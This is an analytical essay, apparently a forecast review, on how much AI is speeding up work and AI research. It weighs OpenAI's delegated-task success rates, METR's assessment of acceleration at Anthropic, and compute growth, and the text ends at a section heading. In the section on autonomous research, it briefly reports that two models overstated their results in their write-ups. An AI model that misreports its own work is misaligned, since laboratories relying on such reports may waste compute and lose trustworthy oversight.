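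The timing suggests that AI was not the main cause of the early decline. April 2023 was a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when models could handle software tasks of a few minutes and could hardly replace an analyst. Interest rates had risen sharply over the previous year, and many companies had overhired during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. AI is a more plausible cause of the weak hiring in 2026, when agents could do much more. A better test would compare white-collar jobs in which AI does well with those in which it does badly, rather than comparing all white-collar jobs with the rest of the economy.

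Layoff announcements are an unreliable measure of how many jobs AI has replaced. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that companies had attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026. That count may include cuts that companies made because of poor sales but attributed to AI, and it may miss cases where companies replaced people with AI without saying so. A count of layoffs also can't include jobs that companies left unfilled.

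### Why these figures cannot date AI's abilities

After a better model comes out, a company has to buy access, check that the model is secure, connect it to the company's files and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Managers then have to reorganize the work, because faster analysis helps little if the reports still wait two weeks for approval. Profits can change only after that, and researchers then have to collect and publish the figures. An August 2026 survey of companies' recent profits therefore probably reflects mostly the models of 2025, when the best agent could finish 2.5% of the freelance projects.

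The effect may also be too small to see at first. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily each saved a tenth of their working hours, the total saving would be 1.6% of all employee hours. Spread over three years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is well within normal year-to-year variation. Data center construction is already large enough to appear in GDP, but it is spending on AI rather than output from using it.

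The threshold that Epoch AI observed in its own office makes the delay longer. An employer gains little from work that is 65% right if a person has to check and fix all of it, but could gain a great deal once the work no longer needs checking. Profits could therefore stay flat for years and then rise quickly, even if the models improve steadily throughout.

Hiring could fall before AI can do the work, because an employer who expects AI to do a job next year may leave the post empty now. A rise in profits, by contrast, comes after AI has gained the ability.

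## OpenAI's and Google's records of success on their own research tasks

AI laboratories learn how useful a new model is at work before other employers do, because their researchers start using it at once and the software logs what happens. OpenAI has published two reports based on such records, *Research acceleration* (2026) on September 6 and a follow-up with the same title on November 18. Researchers wanted these tasks done, so nobody picked them for being easy to score. But the tasks had no answer keys, and nobody timed a person doing them.

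### How OpenAI judges a delegated task

OpenAI has an AI agent review sessions in which researchers gave tasks to coding agents and look for evidence of whether each task succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and tracks whether someone had to step in.

In the September report, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

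OpenAI's estimates of how long its tasks take people are less reliable than METR's times, which mostly come from people doing the tasks. Epoch AI makes similar estimates for code changes. Three models each read a change's description, its line counts and a sample of the code, then guess how long the work would have taken, and Epoch AI uses the median. Using the median reduces the effect of one model's odd guess, but it doesn't correct an error that all three share. If OpenAI's estimates were twice as long as they should be, its "two to four hour" tasks would take one to two hours.

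### Success by length and type of task

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November report's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so these rates don't continue the series in the September report.

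Some of the other tasks succeeded with human help. In September OpenAI reported that a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was still true in October, more than 70% of tasks of that length eventually succeeded, and at least half of the successes involved human help.

Success depended more on the type of task than on its length. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the agents failed 75% of the inference tasks, but that figure counts a task as failed even if the agent needed just one hint.

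In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were finishing about a third of one-day tasks without help. Both statements can be true only because the definition allows human help and sets no success rate. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts about AI, gave a 43% chance that the announcement meets a stricter milestone that requires the system to be autonomous.

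### What researchers use agents for

In October the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, it would have cost $23,000. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise since September may come from researchers switching to more expensive models.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. In mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. Running time is a poor measure of an agent's output, since an agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds more to the total than one that fixes a fault in ten minutes.

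OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone who would cut a team of ten to six to keep its agents must think the agents raise each person's output by at least two-thirds. But the question was hypothetical, and METR's 2025 trial showed that people judge this benefit badly, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of output.

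A less subjective sign is that researchers ask one another for technical help less often. Posts to one of OpenAI's main support channels have fallen, and so has attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours. One team has ended its office hours to work on other system improvements. OpenAI found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people.

In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", or careless, low-quality output. OpenAI's usage records fit the first criticism, since high-level planning made up only a tiny share of agents' output from January to August when sorted by stage of research. Interviewees credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews, but said Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One interviewee had "no confidence" that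 people's advantage in ideas would last.

### Google's figures and Naam's argument

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says people remain involved even where parts of the work are becoming automated. According to FutureSearch, the model card puts Gemini 4 Argon below both of Google's "critical capability levels" for AI research, the thresholds at which Google considers a model's abilities a serious risk.

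Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, had already questioned recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). In November, Naam used OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam compared the 80% time horizon from the companies' records of real tasks with the one expected on METR's benchmark for a model with a given ECI score.

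The ECI conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam also compares each company's data with that company's own models instead of the best model from any company, which gives smaller ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If the internal figures are the same 12 and 9 minutes, the benchmark horizons of the companies' own models are about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

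METR's direct measurements support the smaller ratios. METR's November chart puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon was originally about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and the same proportion would give GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of a little over 7 hours. The estimate of 26.7 hours is several times that, so a good part of the 133-fold gap probably comes from the conversion, but the 33-fold gap is harder to dismiss.

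### Where the 12 minutes come from

OpenAI's published success rates imply nearly the same horizon. Two points are enough to determine the curve in METR's formula, and October's two bands can serve as those points if each is placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (170 and 339 minutes). Their success rates of 46% and 35% correspond to log-odds of −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.46. At 80% success the log-odds are 1.39, which requires halving the task length about 3.4 times, from 170 minutes to 16. The same calculation for March gives the other column.

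| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Sixteen minutes is close enough to 12 that Naam's figure is a fair reading of OpenAI's data. But 16 minutes is far below the two to eight hours that the two bands cover. The 50% horizon is much closer to the data and more reliable. It is still about 18 times shorter than METR's 40 hours, so the gap doesn't depend on using the 80% horizon.

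### Why real tasks look so much harder

The addendum to Naam's essay answers three objections: that some delegated tasks are impossible, that the ECI may be the wrong measure, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals.

METR checks that its tasks can be done, but a researcher may ask for a speed-up that doesn't exist or describe a job too vaguely for anyone to finish it. If one task in five is impossible for such reasons, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon would not measure its ability. Removing that fifth from October's figures would raise the success rates to about 58% and 44% and the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes, reducing the gap from 33-fold to about 12-fold. The gap would disappear only if more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks were impossible, which is hard to believe of work that well-paid specialists chose to delegate.

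The two sets of human times also differ because METR times contractors who are new to the code, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows it. If a researcher works three times as fast as a newcomer, a task that OpenAI counts as 12 minutes would take 36 minutes on METR's scale. If one task in five is also impossible, the gap would shrink to about fourfold. The threefold speed and the share of impossible tasks are both guesses, but neither is extreme. Counting every intervention as a failure also widens the gap, because researchers sometimes step in after changing their minds about what they want.

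Selection may instead make Naam's comparison too favorable to the agents. Researchers probably keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, so success on delegated work could be higher than it would be across all their work.

The ECI objection is about the precision of converting ECI scores into time horizons. Naam cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, whose *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) argues that most forecasts of AI have been too slow. Such a conversion uses models that have both an ECI score and a measured horizon. GPT-5 scores 150 and had a 50% horizon of 214 minutes on METR's January suite, and GPT-6 Astra scores 169 and has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If the horizon grows exponentially with ECI between these two points, it doubles every 5.4 points of ECI. Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, would then have a horizon of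 about 17 hours, but the uncertainty in its ECI score alone gives a range of 12 to 27 hours. The conversion adds more error, because the two horizons come from different task suites and a model can gain ECI points from tests unrelated to software. An error by a factor of two or three in either direction would be unsurprising, but a factor of 33 would be surprising.

Anthropic is also unlikely to be far enough ahead for the benchmark estimates to hold. On the same line, a horizon 33 times longer requires a lead of about 27 ECI points, as large as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's best public model is roughly level with OpenAI's. Anthropic's researchers may still delegate more tasks, or delegate them better. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "led" means doing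 most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, so the figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's rate of unaided success. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds that people will still be needed for the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. If so, even 100% success on delegated tasks would not automate research.

Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a week of real work unsupervised. The conclusion that AI is "dramatically inferior" to its benchmark scores is less well supported, because much of the gap could come from unclear requests and different ways of counting time. Needing a clearer request is a different weakness from being unable to write the code, though both may be equally serious problems for an employer.

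A laboratory could determine how much of the gap reflects the agents' ability by giving people a random sample of the delegated tasks. Researchers who had not seen the agents' results would first mark which requests were clear and possible. Colleagues would then attempt the tasks from the same written instructions while being timed. If they finished 95% of the tasks in the two-to-four-hour band, compared with the agents' 46%, the agents would have a large shortfall in ability. If they finished only 60%, problems with the requests would explain most of the agents' failures. Timing people would also replace the estimated task times with measured ones.

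### Whether real performance is growing more slowly

Naam also claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon lengthened far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict. Slower growth matters more for forecasts than a constant gap between real and benchmark tasks. If horizons on real tasks were always 33 times shorter than METR's, they would still double as often and would reach any given length about five doublings later, a delay of 18 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If they are growing more slowly, the delay gets longer every year.

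The 80% horizon is a poor way to test this. Calculated from OpenAI's two bands, it grew only 1.3 times between March and October, which would mean a doubling time of about 19 months. But if March's success rate on the longer tasks had been 12% instead of 13%, the March horizon would have been 17 minutes, and the horizon would have shrunk by October. If the rate had been 14%, the March horizon would have been 9 minutes, and it would have nearly doubled. Success rates for shorter tasks, which lie closer to the 80% point, would give a steadier estimate.

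The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 over the same seven months and is much less sensitive to such small differences. It therefore doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's current 3.6 months but faster than the seven months in METR's original paper. So OpenAI's figures give some support to the claim that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, but almost none to the claim that it is barely improving at real work.

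Even the five-month estimate assumes that researchers kept delegating the same kinds of tasks, and OpenAI warns that they may not have. A change in the mix of tasks can raise the success rate even if the agent hasn't improved. For example, an agent that always finishes 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks would succeed 36% of the time if monitoring made up a fifth of its tasks and inference the rest, but 52% of the time if monitoring made up half. Researchers may instead delegate harder work as their trust grows, in which case the success rate will understate the improvement. OpenAI reported in September that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks was becoming more common, which suggests that harder work is holding the success rate down, but a shift toward easier kinds of tasks could be raising it by more.

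OpenAI could separate the two effects by using its existing data to calculate each month's success rate for a fixed mix of work types. Rerunning a sample of March's tasks with each new model would be even better, because the tasks within each type may also have changed.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a related design with human participants, who were randomly assigned to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times between two models released four months apart. Because the task was fixed, changes in what people delegate can't have affected that result. But the study covers only one task, whose result a computer can time, so it doesn't show whether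 work that depends on judgment is speeding up as well.

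## METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 trying to estimate AI research acceleration, the factor by which AI progress is faster than it would be without help from AI. Logs of delegated tasks can be used to measure how often an agent finishes a piece of research, but not whether the laboratory as a whole is improving its models faster. METR also couldn't observe how 2026 would have gone without Claude, so it had to infer the acceleration from how quickly Anthropic's models had improved and what else had changed at the company.

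### Access and redactions

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the inquiry ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR employees. METR, which called its access unprecedented, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts of a future model's performance.

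Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more ability a developer gets from the same compute) and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

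Readers therefore can't check the central conclusion, though statisticians have been able to check METR's time horizons. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter. METR says much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain very unsure about it.

METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

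### Progress at about twice the earlier rate

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic can include models in it that nobody outside the company has tested. Todd (2026) guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the AECI contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch AI's index. If so, it gives more weight to tasks that are easy to verify and that Anthropic's models do especially well.

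METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models on the AECI | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

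A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic's models gained nearly as much in the past year as they would have in two years at the old pace. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

Epoch AI's own scores for Anthropic's public models point to a similar speed-up of about 1.8 times since September 2025. This makes it less likely that the speed-up comes from Anthropic's choice of tests, but the check is only partial because the two indexes share a method and probably many benchmarks.

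The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to reconcile with a doubling. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic may also have sped up more than other companies. This would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic got a boost from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

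Many people had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

### One jump or a steeper trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, began a new family of models above Anthropic's Opus line and scored far higher than earlier models. Critics of the doubling can therefore offer a simpler interpretation, that Anthropic's progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at nearly its old rate. Mowshowitz always doubted this interpretation but considers it valid for anyone who looks only at public models.

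An invented example shows why the unreleased models matter. Three laboratories start at 150 points in October 2025, after years of gaining 14 points a year. One doubles its pace to 28 points a year. The other two each jump 7 points in April 2026. One of them then returns to its old pace, and the other continues at 21 points a year.

| Date | Jump, then 14 a year | Jump, then 21 a year | Steady 28 a year |
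|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| April 2026 | 164 | 164 | 164 |
| July 2026 | 167.5 | 169.3 | 171 |
| October 2026 | 171 | 174.5 | 178 |
| October 2027, if the pace holds | 185 | 195.5 | 206 |

The three are level in April and differ by at most 3.5 points by July, which is less than the uncertainty in a single top model's score on Epoch AI's index. Only the latest models' scores can distinguish them, and a laboratory has those models months before the public does. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9 times.

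METR argues that these later scores are too high to be explained by a jump alone. dprkay accepts this but finds that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The multiple is 1.69 if the new slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to learn to use it. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached about twice the old rate.

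METR also says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If this means that Mythos Preview used no more compute than the existing trend predicted, it would weaken the case for a jump. But METR may only mean that compute has not been doubling faster since then, and the public version of the assessment doesn't make clear which. dprkay points out that Mythos Preview was much better than Claude Opus 4.7. If better methods explained the difference, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless Anthropic trained it with unusually little compute.

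The Opus models have since been catching up, at nearly 35 points a year on dprkay's trend line. This may be partly due to distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger one's output. A smaller model can't keep catching up this way forever, so a trend that includes many recent Opus models may be too steep.

The evidence also comes from few models. Two of the unreleased ones have the same dates as public models, so they don't extend the record. METR (2026) later identified one of these, "Model 3 Early", as a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. A jump with no later speed-up now looks unlikely, especially since Kaplan's December charts show another internal model well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2. But the slope could still be about 1.6 or about 1.9, and forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on which is right.

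### How much of the increase AI explains

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. With progress at 1.9 times its earlier rate, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) overstates METR's view by describing it as attributing almost all of the acceleration to AI.

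The argument depends partly on ruling out other explanations for the faster progress. Training compute grew throughout, but steady growth was already part of the earlier trend, so it can't explain why progress sped up. Hiring is a more serious alternative. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, one as the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, which is marked only as a "non-AI factor".

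EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls on the company's Slack, some people estimated speedups as high as 12 times. METR gave these estimates little weight because the respondents hadn't thought about them for long. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions. In METR's 2025 trial, developers had been wrong even about whether AI sped up their work or slowed it down.

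The 80% figure is the least well-supported number in the assessment, because AI's share of the acceleration depends on how METR interpreted interviews and redacted data. The acceleration itself is based on test scores that follow a published method.

### Why tripling labor does not triple progress

The labor uplift from AI is larger than the acceleration it produces. Research needs compute as well as people, and AI that writes code faster doesn't give a laboratory more chips. A simple formula from economics describes the relationship:

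progress = labor^a × compute^(1 − a)

Here a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much progress depends on labor. If labor and compute matter equally, a is 0.5. If AI then triples the laboratory's effective labor and compute stays the same, progress is multiplied by 3^0.5, or about 1.7. Doubling progress would take four times the labor.

| Value of a | Progress if labor triples | Labor needed to double progress |
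|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| 0.43 | 1.6 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.2 times | 2.7 times |

Nobody has measured *a*. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a lab would need about five times the labor to double its progress, which corresponds to *a* = 0.43. Anthropic's estimate of the labor required is much higher, so Anthropic evidently thinks progress depends more on compute than Redwood does.

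The formula can also be used to estimate the labor uplift from the rate of progress. If AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, it must have tripled the company's effective labor if a is 0.5, or multiplied it by about six if a is 0.3. Redwood Research's essay treats a fourfold uplift as surprisingly high. If METR is right about the acceleration and AI's share of it, an uplift of that size had become quite plausible by October.

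Counting code gives a less reliable estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer but says this overstates the gain in productivity. Eight times the labor would mean 2.8 times the progress when a is 0.5, the top of METR's interval. Some of the extra code is probably for low-value tasks that engineers would once have skipped.

### Compute, experiments and judgment as bottlenecks

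Under the formula above, enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of compute, which is probably too optimistic for large changes. Suppose a researcher spends five days writing an experiment and analyzing its results, and the computer takes another five days to run it. If AI makes the researcher three times as fast, the cycle shrinks from ten days to 6.7, a speed-up of 1.5 times. Even an infinitely fast researcher would wait five days for the computer, so the speed-up could never exceed two times.

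Laboratories can loosen this limit because faster researchers have time to design smaller experiments that answer the same question, find errors before a run starts, and make the training software more efficient. They can also run more experiments in parallel, but only if they have the chips, and the agents that help them use chips too. Linch adds that research has steep diminishing returns, because people find the easiest ideas first. Linch doubts that the physicists at Los Alamos would have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

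According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This is important if true, but Anthropic redacted the details. The finding also describes work in which AI speeds up only part of the job. As agents take over more of the engineering, the remaining steps take up a larger share of the time, so a bottleneck that barely slows research at twice the old pace could slow it greatly at five times.

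dprkay names some inputs that may run short. Spending on tokens per researcher can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable, and reinforcement learning may already use so much of the training compute that its share can't double again. Experts also take years to train, so a company that has been growing by hiring them will eventually find fewer to hire.

Research judgment is harder to buy than chips, and choosing a good experiment can save weeks of compute. Running experiments faster doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet produce major advances in the core of model training without people, although some researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic found a similar weakness in its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's finding of "subtle yet pervasive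 failures of judgment", such as overrating how new a small variation on existing work is.

### Anthropic's R&D automation index

Anthropic also publishes its own estimate of how much of its research AI performs, called the automation index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the index as one of three public measures, along with how well people oversee agents and how the company allocates its compute. The index sorts AI research and development work into levels by how much of it Claude does. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

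The tasks that Claude leads are not fully automated, because someone still has to choose them, supervise them and decide what to do with the results. The other 74% includes work that Claude helps with but does not lead.

The share is also a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none. The team would then work 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To triple the team's output, AI would also have to make the remaining tasks more than twice as fast. If Claude leads mostly quick tasks, they would have taken less than 26% of researchers' time, and the gain would be smaller.

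Claude did much of the rating of its own contribution, which is a weakness in the measure. If Claude consistently overrated itself, both figures would be too high, but this would not create a rise from under 1% to 26%. A change in the rater or in how people record their work could. Anthropic could test for such a change by having people and a rival company's model rate the same sample of tasks from both months.

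Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to automating it by the end of that year. The rise has been fast, but it began with the tasks that were easiest to hand over. Anyone forecasting the rest has to assume that the methods that automated writing training code will also automate choosing research directions.

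### When AI does the research alone

Results are much less impressive when agents work without researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI had two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. If the human method had cut the cost of a training run by 40%, for example, the models' methods would have cut it by 6% and 0.8%.

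Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A laboratory that relied on those reports might use far more compute on a method that barely works. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence of whether they could have invented it.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on two research questions that human researchers had studied but not published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the combination of competent engineering and inadequate research matches what METR and Epoch AI found.

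These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because an agent that is useless as an independent researcher can still speed up a laboratory considerably. Someone who already has a good idea can use an agent to test it in a day instead of a week, even if the agent would never have had the idea. Also, the models in Epoch AI's main comparison came out in the summer, before the strongest ones METR examined.

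METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 more recently, recording its observations on September 23. It had ordinary access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR considered the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

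The speedrun suits an agent well because each attempt is timed and gets a score within minutes or hours. A new approach to pretraining may take months to evaluate, and only a few people in the world can tell early on whether it is promising. Success at the speedrun is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 can do the valuable work of improving a known training program, but it is little evidence of whether the model could choose what to train next.

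### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do, and it includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for meeting this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

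In the first week of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

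METR's numbers don't show whether progress had doubled. The central estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and the interval extends well to either side. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall progress, which may be slower if judgment is improving less. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause, and METR's guess of 80% easily meets that standard.

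The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 still treated the threshold as not yet met, and Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's estimate from a few days before. On November 10, a day after releasing the model, Anthropic amended its S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

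The policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. That is sensible for a safety rule, because a company that waited for proof might train its next model before it had enough data. But it makes the announcement weak evidence about how fast Anthropic was moving in November. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) describes many people revising their forecasts after METR's report. The report is a better reason to revise them than the announcement, since it at least gives a measured rate and an interval.

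## Chips, power and money behind AI progress

METR's estimate covers one year at one company, so anyone forecasting 2027 has to judge whether that pace can last. AI progress comes from more compute, better methods and more research labor, and AI now does some of that research. Each of these three can partly replace the others. For example, a developer that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally capable model with half the chips.

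These inputs grow at very different rates. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5. The figure for agents comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The figure for training methods is much less certain and comes from a secondhand summary, Aigazine's *Epoch AI shows 21400 efficiency gains driven by compute scaling*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | What could limit it |
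|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5 times | Developers' share of the world's chips |
| Compute in the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Factories, power and money |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 times | The pace of new chip generations |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | Memory speed |
| Efficiency of training methods | Perhaps 10 times | Ideas, and the compute to test them |

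### How laboratories outgrow the chip supply

The compute in chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, after ChatGPT came out, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next chips, Rubin.

Each dollar buys 49% more performance every year, so for compute to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending must rise by about 68% a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a similar figure for growth in the big cloud companies' capital spending, about 70% a year. More than half the growth in compute therefore comes from bigger budgets, and the rest from better chips.

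The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent, as defined in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

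The two laboratories' share of the world's compute can't exceed 100%. In Epoch AI's example from May, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles in 2.5 years. But the total grew only 2.6-fold in the most recent year Epoch AI measured. At that rate, their share would double in 1.6 years and reach 80% in a little over three.

After that, the laboratories could grow only as fast as the chip supply. To keep the supply growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 each year. Two years of this would raise annual spending from $1 trillion to more than $7 trillion, or several percent of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

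### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models

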